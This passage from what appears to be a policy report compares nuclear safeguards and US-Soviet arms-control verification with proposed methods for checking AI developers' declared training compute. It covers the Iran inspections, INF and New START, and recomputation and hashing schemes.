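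Syria allowed inspectors to visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything in Syria's declared inventory. Syria said the particles had come from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely. Syria refused further visits to Dair Alzour and access to three other sites that might have been connected with it. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection but never did. Its request for one in North Korea had ended with that country announcing its withdrawal from the treaty, and several governments on the IAEA's Board did not want to press Syria.

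In May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. Inspectors obtained samples from the three other sites only in 2024 and found uranium particles at one.

Israel bombed the reactor before Syria could finish it and before the inspectors knew it existed. The attack destroyed much of the evidence, which is partly why the IAEA needed nearly four years to reach a conclusion and could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

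### Iran since 2015

Iran's case is the longest. An exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear facilities in 2002, and the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Russia and China did not block action then. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not comply, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

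Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It also accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran was complying, according to IAEA reports, when the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits. It stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed many of the cameras in June 2022.

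The IAEA calls the result a loss of "continuity of knowledge", which means that inspectors who lose oversight for long enough lose track (The Korea Times, 2026). Each inventory depends on the previous one and on a record of everything that has changed since. If inspectors miss a year at a centrifuge workshop, they can't repair the gap by coming back, because they don't know how many machines left or where they went. Until June 2025, inspectors could still measure the uranium that Iran declared, but they were increasingly unsure how many centrifuges it might have elsewhere.

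Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days. Hardly anyone had disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, as Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* points out, but that agreement did not prevent the strikes.

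Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

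In February 2026, Iran wrote to the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). A second and longer war began on February 28. An interim deal in June briefly seemed to allow inspectors to return, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the full title of Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

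### What inspectors know about Iran now

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most sensitive stock, from before the June 2025 strikes, is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. By early December 2026, they had not seen it for almost 18 months, and the IAEA had told its members that it could not give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts.

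The latest inspection described in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) took place on September 12–15 at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Inspectors have therefore kept access to the site that matters least for a bomb. Iran also declared a new plant at Isfahan, which matters more for a bomb, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material.

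Iranian officials say they are keeping inspectors out because the strikes made safe access impossible, and that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president is threatening to attack nuclear sites again. They also worry about who will get the inspectors' information, especially since the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program. These are serious concerns for a country under attack, since a list of what survived and where would help anyone choosing targets. But Iran had been cutting back monitoring since 2021, and the IAEA says Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

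A gap of this length would in one way be worse at a data center, because a count of the chips afterward would not show how much computation they had done. Stored uranium does not increase while nobody is looking, and inspectors who find it again can measure it. If inspectors lost sight of the earlier example's 20,000 chips for 540 days, about as long as they have been shut out of Iran's bombed sites, the chips could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization.

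### The referral and the veto

On September 9, 2026, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favor, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board had also found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, for refusing to open the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

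The negotiators of the 2015 deal had tried to get around the veto. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany made a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

This worked formally, but Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force. The deal protected the sanctions from a veto but not the panel of experts that monitored compliance with them. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's argument that the 2015 resolution had expired in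 October 2025, leaving no legal basis for even holding the meeting.

The Council discussed the Board's referral on October 27. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, again asked Iran for access, and diplomats regarded the referral as largely symbolic (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Three weeks later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany returned to the Board and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

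### Why nobody demands a challenge inspection

The IAEA has carried out a special inspection only once, in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives members a much stronger right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the territory of another member they suspect of cheating. Inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state may not refuse them, though it can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

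No member demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that countries do not invoke these inspections when a great power backs the violator. The essay draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, compiled at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, but gives no figures for this claim.

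A patron could have this effect even without a veto over the inspection. It can punish the accuser in other dealings or demand an inspection of the accuser's own sites. If the inspectors do find something, the patron can protect the violator in the Security Council, and the accuser would then have suffered retaliation for a finding that led to no action.

Syria fits this account. It joined the Convention in 2013 under Russia's protection, and then used chemical weapons again. Other members relied on fact-finding missions and on a joint investigation with the UN, which Russia ended with a veto in 2017. The members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, but none demanded a challenge inspection.

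Patrons can't be the whole explanation, because members have not challenged countries without patrons either. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation. It also risks a search that finds nothing, which would embarrass it and make the suspect look innocent. Governments often have quieter ways to raise a suspicion, and a right that nobody has used for decades becomes harder to use for the first time.

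For a future AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an unusual reading from compute monitoring would start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. This would remove one obstacle, but the host state could still refuse to let inspectors into a data center, as North Korea refused the IAEA even though the agency itself made the request and based it on laboratory evidence.

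### What the cases have in common

In North Korea, Syria and Iran, inspectors with limited access and no power to punish the state found good evidence that a declaration was incomplete. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to verify a stronger party's declarations. But the inspectors usually relied on American satellite imagery, American and Israeli intelligence agencies, or Iranian exiles to learn where to look, and much of their proof came from uranium and plutonium particles. Compute inspectors could receive similar tips, but they would have no such particles to analyse. Iraq before 1991 shows how routine inspection performed without good tips or environmental sampling.

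Inspectors' access was more fragile than their ability to detect violations. Iraq tolerated inspectors for seven years under sanctions and the threat of force. North Korea let them monitor the freeze for eight years while it received oil, and Iran accepted the fullest monitoring for about five, at first in return for sanctions relief. In all three countries, access shrank or ended after the pressure weakened or the benefits stopped. South Africa was the exception because its government wanted the inspectors there.

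Force had a mixed effect on inspectors' access, so the record does not clearly show that they needed stronger enforcement behind them. Inspectors left Iraq before the bombing in 1998 and before the invasion in 2003. The strikes of June 2025 stopped them from visiting Isfahan and gave Iran its reason for closing the damaged sites. Sanctions and threats sometimes gained inspectors access, but attacks tended to end it unless, as in Iraq in 1991, the attacker won the war and dictated the terms.

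These six cases can't give a success rate for inspection, because they are famous for something going wrong or, in South Africa, for something going unusually well. They leave out the many countries where safeguards ran quietly for decades, some of which may have complied because they expected inspectors to catch them if they cheated, and any country that cheated and was never found out. The world did learn of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which ran under a treaty with no inspections, but Wasil and colleagues note that the information came from defectors.

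All five countries were also far weaker than the United States, and none had its own veto in the Security Council. If an AI inspectorate reported the United States or China to the Council for a false compute declaration, that country could veto any sanctions against itself.

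## How have equally strong rivals checked each other?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto any Security Council resolution, and neither could disarm the other by force without risking nuclear war. They still agreed to limit some of their weapons, and they checked compliance by watching and inspecting each other. Their treaties, and later ones between the United States and Russia, are the closest precedent for verifying declarations by a party the verifier cannot stop.

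Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguish arms control verification from nuclear safeguards. Safeguards monitor activity inside a state, whereas in arms control each state compares what it observes of the other with the restrictions both accepted. Panda and McKeon, who both have a background in nuclear weapons policy, say that people writing about AI often switch between the two without distinguishing them. A US-Chinese agreement on training runs would be arms control, even if its inspectors used the IAEA's seals and cameras.

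Bilateral and multilateral treaties differ in who does the inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. Hundreds of countries could hardly all inspect one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. When there are only two parties, each government mainly has to convince itself that the other is complying.

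New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set up a joint commission where either party could raise a complaint, but the commission could not impose a ruling. A party whose complaint was not resolved could tolerate the violation, match it or withdraw. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. New START required three months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Under both treaties, the departing party only had to decide that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

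### Permission to look

The United States and the Soviet Union were already photographing each other's missile sites by satellite when they signed their first limits on strategic weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, in 1972. Both agreements relied entirely on "national technical means", which are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites, that need no permission from the state observed. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately conceal things in ways that would impede verification.

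Promises not to interfere with monitoring or use concealment made hiding a violation in itself. All 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database come from bilateral treaties. The INF Treaty went further and let each side ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters so that satellites could see inside. New START's ban on concealment made an exception for existing practices at bases for intercontinental missiles, according to a U.S. State Department fact sheet (2010).

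Satellites exposed at least one serious violation. In 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States could not make them take it down, but said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989, the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Detection changed Soviet behavior, but it took six years and a Soviet government that badly wanted the next treaty.

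### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because the main Soviet weapon, the SS-20, traveled on a truck and was easy to hide. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the two governments exchanged lists of the number, location and technical characteristics of everything the treaty covered, and updated them every six months. Inspectors checked the first lists in 1988, watched the missiles being destroyed and later made short-notice visits. By May 1991, the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

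Destroying the declared missiles did not rule out new ones. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked like part of the SS-20 from the outside, so a truck that seemed to be carrying an SS-25 could have been carrying an SS-20. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched every truck that left. They could measure large vehicles, X-ray missiles and have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made parts of the American Pershing II missile.

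The scanner led to a dispute in March 1990, when Soviet officials moved some missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans could X-ray them. The two governments agreed on the procedures and the inspections went on. Each had people living at the other's factory, which gave both a reason to keep the arrangement working.

The inspectors at Votkinsk had very good evidence about that factory but almost none about any other. Short-notice inspections covered only sites that a party had declared, including ones it had since closed. The United States had at first proposed a right to inspect anywhere, but it retreated in 1987, when the Soviet Union showed signs of accepting, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors at American weapons laboratories and intelligence sites. The Soviet declarations also omitted SS-23s, a banned type of missile, that the Soviet Union had supplied to East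 Germany. East Germany disclosed them in 1990.

### Counting warheads under a cover

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warheads were harder to count than the missiles and bombers because one missile can carry several under its nose cone, where satellites cannot see them.

Under New START, each side declared its totals twice a year and reported movements in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check against the lists. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, 10 at bases with deployed weapons and 8 at sites with only non-deployed ones.

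The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warhead counts. When they arrived at a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead, which hid its design but not the number.

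The strength of this check depends on the amount of cheating. Suppose a country has 300 deployed missiles and 60 of them, a fifth, carry more warheads than declared. If inspectors pick 10 missiles at random over a year, the chance that they find at least one false entry is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only six missiles are overloaded, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and reaches only about 64% after five years of such inspections. Spot checks therefore make large-scale cheating risky, but a party could well get away with a few extra warheads for years.

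The verified total also rested partly on a convention that counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more. Bombers are not normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so inspectors would usually have found none to count. The two governments accepted a less accurate figure because both could check it.

### Three inspections or seven

Spot checks always leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. Disagreement over this helped to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven, down from an earlier demand of 20. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit some suspicious sites, which would also have given them opportunities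 to spy.

In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable, not the results of a calculation. American opponents of a ban pointed out that a cheater could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but the cheater would have needed suitable rock, a secret excavation and a way to contain the evidence. Opponents assumed this would be easy and supporters assumed it would be hard, and the science did not settle the question.

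The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside. It did not ban underground tests, and the two countries then carried out more than a thousand. Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the wider ban. A scientific group later spent two decades developing and testing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, whose monitoring system has 337 facilities. That treaty has never entered into force.

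### How the treaties ended

All inspections under the INF Treaty ended on June 1, 2001, as the treaty had planned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty's missile ban remained in force. In 2013, the United States told Russia it suspected that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the ban. Russia denied this and accused the United States of other violations. Russia later deployed three battalions of the missile and kept a fourth at a training site, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

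The INF Treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher at longer ranges if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had used this exception to develop the 9M729, testing it from a fixed launcher to ranges over 500 km and then from a mobile launcher to ranges under 500 km. Each test could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a banned missile. An AI developer might similarly train several models below a compute threshold and then merge them.

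Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have caught this, because a different company made the missile elsewhere. The United States found it with its own intelligence, but six years of complaints did not get Russia to comply. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and the treaty lapsed on August 2, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Later that month, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. Besides responding to Russia's violation, American officials also wanted to match the missiles of China, which had never been a party to the treaty.

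New START failed differently. By February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia closed all its sites to inspectors, saying that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's main stated grievance was that the West wanted to defeat it in that war, so a dispute over the war was now blocking access to missile bases. In response, the United States stopped sending its own data and notifications.

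This gave the United States an unplanned test of how much it could learn without inspectors. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In its report on 2024, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but said it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence were apparently enough to rule out a big violation. Inspections and data would have helped with a small one, though the State Department acknowledged that even those would not have removed all doubt. It did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

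The New START treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits if the United States did the same, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

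Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his administration called for talks that included China. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their declaration contained no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). For now, no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals, and neither country has a right to inspect the other's missiles.

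### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some respected outside scientists found the official story plausible.

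Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts still denied having a weapons program. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

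The 1991 visits suggest that inspections might only have deepened the suspicion, rather than stopped the program. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. It may also be in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention but failed, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls.

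### From missiles to chips

American and Soviet missile counts were believable because a false count had to survive several checks at once. A country that cheated needed its lists, identifying numbers and movement reports to match both what inspectors found at a base of their choice and photographs its rival took without asking permission. It also helped that missiles were large, came from a few known factories and took years to develop.

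Chips share some of these advantages. They also come from very few factories, and inspectors could give each one an identifying number. The huge number of chips hardly changes the odds that a random check will find a false entry, because those odds depend on the share of entries that are false. Suppose a country declares a million chips and 20,000 of them, or 2%, are not where the list puts them. Inspectors who looked for about 114 chips chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But 2% matters more here than it did with missiles. Six overloaded missiles out of 300 would not have changed the nuclear balance, while 20,000 chips are enough for the whole 90-day training run in the earlier example. The check would also miss any chips left off the list.

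Training runs are harder to verify than missiles. A missile with four warheads will still have four when an inspector arrives next month, unless someone changes it, but a chip looks the same whatever it computed yesterday. Inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how the bombs worked, but to check a training run they might need data on how busy the chips were, how they were connected and what they were running. Daley places a large computing cluster between a missile silo and a fermenter, because it is easy to see from outside but can serve businesses, researchers and armies at once.

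Negotiators could follow the bomber rule's approach and agree on a figure that is easy to check, even if it is somewhat wrong. For example, they could count every chip as running at 40% utilization for each hour it is switched on, so inspectors would not have to measure its actual speed. But a developer who reached 60% would then get 50% more compute than the treaty counted. The rule would also count any other work the chips did as training.

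The political conditions that produced strict arms control verification may be harder to copy than the procedures. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for verification. START I (1991) scored highest at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The scores don't measure how well a treaty worked, and the INF Treaty ranks third even though it spent its last 18 years without inspections. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow were equally motivated and able to insist on strict checks.

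China has been less willing to accept nuclear limits. It has less reason to agree because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). A country behind in AI chips could object to a compute cap for the same reason. Daley's hypothetical agreement has no cap and would avoid that objection, but the weaker party would still have to show its rival how far behind it was.

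## With full access to a data center, can inspectors confirm the declared compute?

Suppose the developer in the running example wants inspectors to believe its declaration of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspectors know where its 20,000 chips are, and the developer gives them full access to the data center. From documents alone, they could catch a gross misstatement if the figures were inconsistent. With a few hundred random spot checks, they could in principle show that false records cover less than about 1% of the chips' time. But most of the stronger methods are still designs or laboratory tests, and researchers have mainly tested them on inference (running finished models) rather than training.

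### Comparing the figures

A regulator can do the least intrusive check without visiting the data center. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator ask for two calculations of the training compute, one from the model and one from the machines, and compare them. The regulator could also make its own estimate from the developer's electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them at full power for 90 days would use about 30 million kilowatt-hours. The EU would need little new law for this, because the AI Act already requires developers to document their compute and energy consumption and lets the Commission ask for the documents.

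Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of a violation only if the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. A smaller gap might lead the regulator to ask for a more detailed justification. For the example run, a second estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be an honest disagreement, even though it would move the run above a 10²⁶ threshold.

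Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison would also miss fraud by a developer who falsified the figures consistently, because the regulator only checks the developer's statements against one another. To detect such fraud, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

A regulator could also use scaling laws to infer training compute from the finished model's performance. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers say are well below the threshold. The method doesn't require any trade secrets, but a developer with unusually efficient methods would seem to have used more compute than it did.

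If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own records for billing and monitoring performance. A bill for tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network over several months is good evidence of a large training run. The records also give an upper limit on its size, since the customer can't have used more compute than it rented. In the example, 20,000 chips at full 16-bit speed for 90 days could have done 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2.5 times the declared figure.

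Erben and colleagues point out that these records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied or are the same firm. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to get the records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data to prove compliance. The records would be even weaker evidence between rival states. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that in the worst case a government and all its domestic companies work together.

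### Counting and guarding the machines

Inspectors inside the building can count the chips themselves, so they get the same ceiling as the cloud records give without having to trust a company. The count also gives them the total chip-time they need for the random checks described below. In the example, that total is 20,000 chips × 2,160 hours, or 43.2 million chip-hours.

Inspectors still wouldn't know what the chips did. AI chips have built-in counters that record how busy they are, but the developer controls the hardware and software that produce the readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that inspectors could rely on such counters only with tamper-resistant monitoring that doesn't yet exist.

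Seals can help show that nobody has moved or replaced the chips between visits. Cankaya treats them as a useful extra layer but doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable state. The working paper therefore calls for continuous physical monitoring of the outer perimeter, who enters the building and which machines they touch. This could involve cameras, sensors and vetted guards from different backgrounds. It would be more intrusive than the monitoring at Votkinsk, where American inspectors mostly watched what came out of the gate.

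### Running the work again

Training consists of many small steps in which the chips process a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's parameters. Developers periodically save the parameters as checkpoints. An inspector who has one checkpoint, the data that came next and the training code can repeat the steps that followed, which is called recomputation. The result should match the next checkpoint. If it doesn't, something in the record is probably false or missing.

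In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity. Regulators would monitor the chip supply chain and regularly inspect the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version of this logging in which each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its memory, which holds part of the model, or a short fingerprint of that memory.

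The developer would then hand over a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and code. Inspectors would re-run parts of the training and check whether the results matched the parameters that the chips had saved. They could also test whether each checkpoint showed signs of having memorized the data it had supposedly just been trained on. Without the saved parameters, a transcript could be internally consistent and still not describe what these chips were doing.

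Recomputation takes little compute because inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the training run. Suppose each step of the example run uses 16 million tokens. One step then takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷), or 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the whole run has about 1.3 million steps. Repeating 300 of them would take 0.023% of the original compute, or about four days on 100 of the same chips. The developer would also have to supply the model as it stood before each chosen step, so it would need to save checkpoints often or let inspectors repeat extra steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

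In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put on-chip logging one to five years away, while Erben and colleagues said the technology for Shavit's full scheme was not yet available. The scheme is also politically difficult because both sides have to trust a log written by a chip that one of them, or its ally, may have designed. Rivals would also have to find or build a data center that both trusted for the re-running.

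### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever find a complex chip they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding components, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

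Cankaya's system therefore lets each side use its own computers and compare the results. It works roughly as follows:

1. Network taps, which are devices that copy passing traffic, sit on the cables connecting a group of AI chips with the outside. They turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work out the data from it. The verifier receives only the hashes.
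2. The developer keeps the data itself, plus a list of what the chips were doing and when.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and asks to check the work behind them.
4. The developer feeds the matching data into a small, isolated computer room inside its own building. The developer, the verifier and a third party each have a set of computers there that they trust, and all three sets repeat the computation.
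5. If the three answers agree, the room releases a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes it checked.

The developer fails outright if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. If the data matches but the recomputed answer differs from the record, the record may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three sets of computers give different results, and then no result leaves the room.

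Both sides need to inspect only a few simple parts, such as the splitters that divide the light in an optical fiber, which can be little more than two glass fibers fused together. A splitter lets the developer see everything the verifier's devices send out and confirm that they aren't leaking secrets. The heavy computing can run on fast chips that the verifier doesn't trust, because a simpler device gives them the inputs but not the expected answer, which a dishonest chip could otherwise copy.

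This design suits inference better than training. During inference, a few hundred chips can work as a closed group, with mostly text and files passing in and out. Training involves thousands of chips constantly exchanging huge amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround a much larger group, perhaps the entire cluster, or sample the traffic between machines. Cankaya lists as an open question whether simple optical splitters will work on such fast connections under realistic conditions.

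### Getting exactly the same answer

Two computers can run the same AI model correctly and get slightly different answers because chips round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. If inspectors have to accept small differences, a dishonest developer can blame a mismatch on rounding.

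Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. The experiments used standard, unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia chips. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results if they used the same model, chip type and software versions, split the model among the chips in the same way, and processed the same number of requests together. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on timing.

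Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so a verifier wouldn't need to own the developer's chips. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the program matched all four types of chip exactly for one of the two main components in each layer. For the other component, it matched all 71 million intermediate values on a text of 4,000 tokens.

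Rounding can therefore help the inspectors, because the last digits will usually be wrong if a developer misstates which chips or software it used. The developer has to record the setup and how many requests the chips processed together at each step, which takes very little storage. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen requests of average length in a day would take about three server processors, and checking 32,000 much longer ones would take about 275. Cankaya would multiply both figures by at least ten to account for the extra computation needed to imitate the rounding.

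All of these tests used inference. Training adds a backward pass, and some of its standard routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable routines are available. Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. An agreement could require them, but nobody has yet shown the same bit-for-bit match for a training run on a rival's computers.

An inexact comparison can still be useful. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that cut the data someone could hide in a 30-billion-parameter model's outputs by more than 99.5%.

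### How many checks are enough

If a share p of the chip-time has a false record, and inspectors check n randomly chosen pieces of it, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

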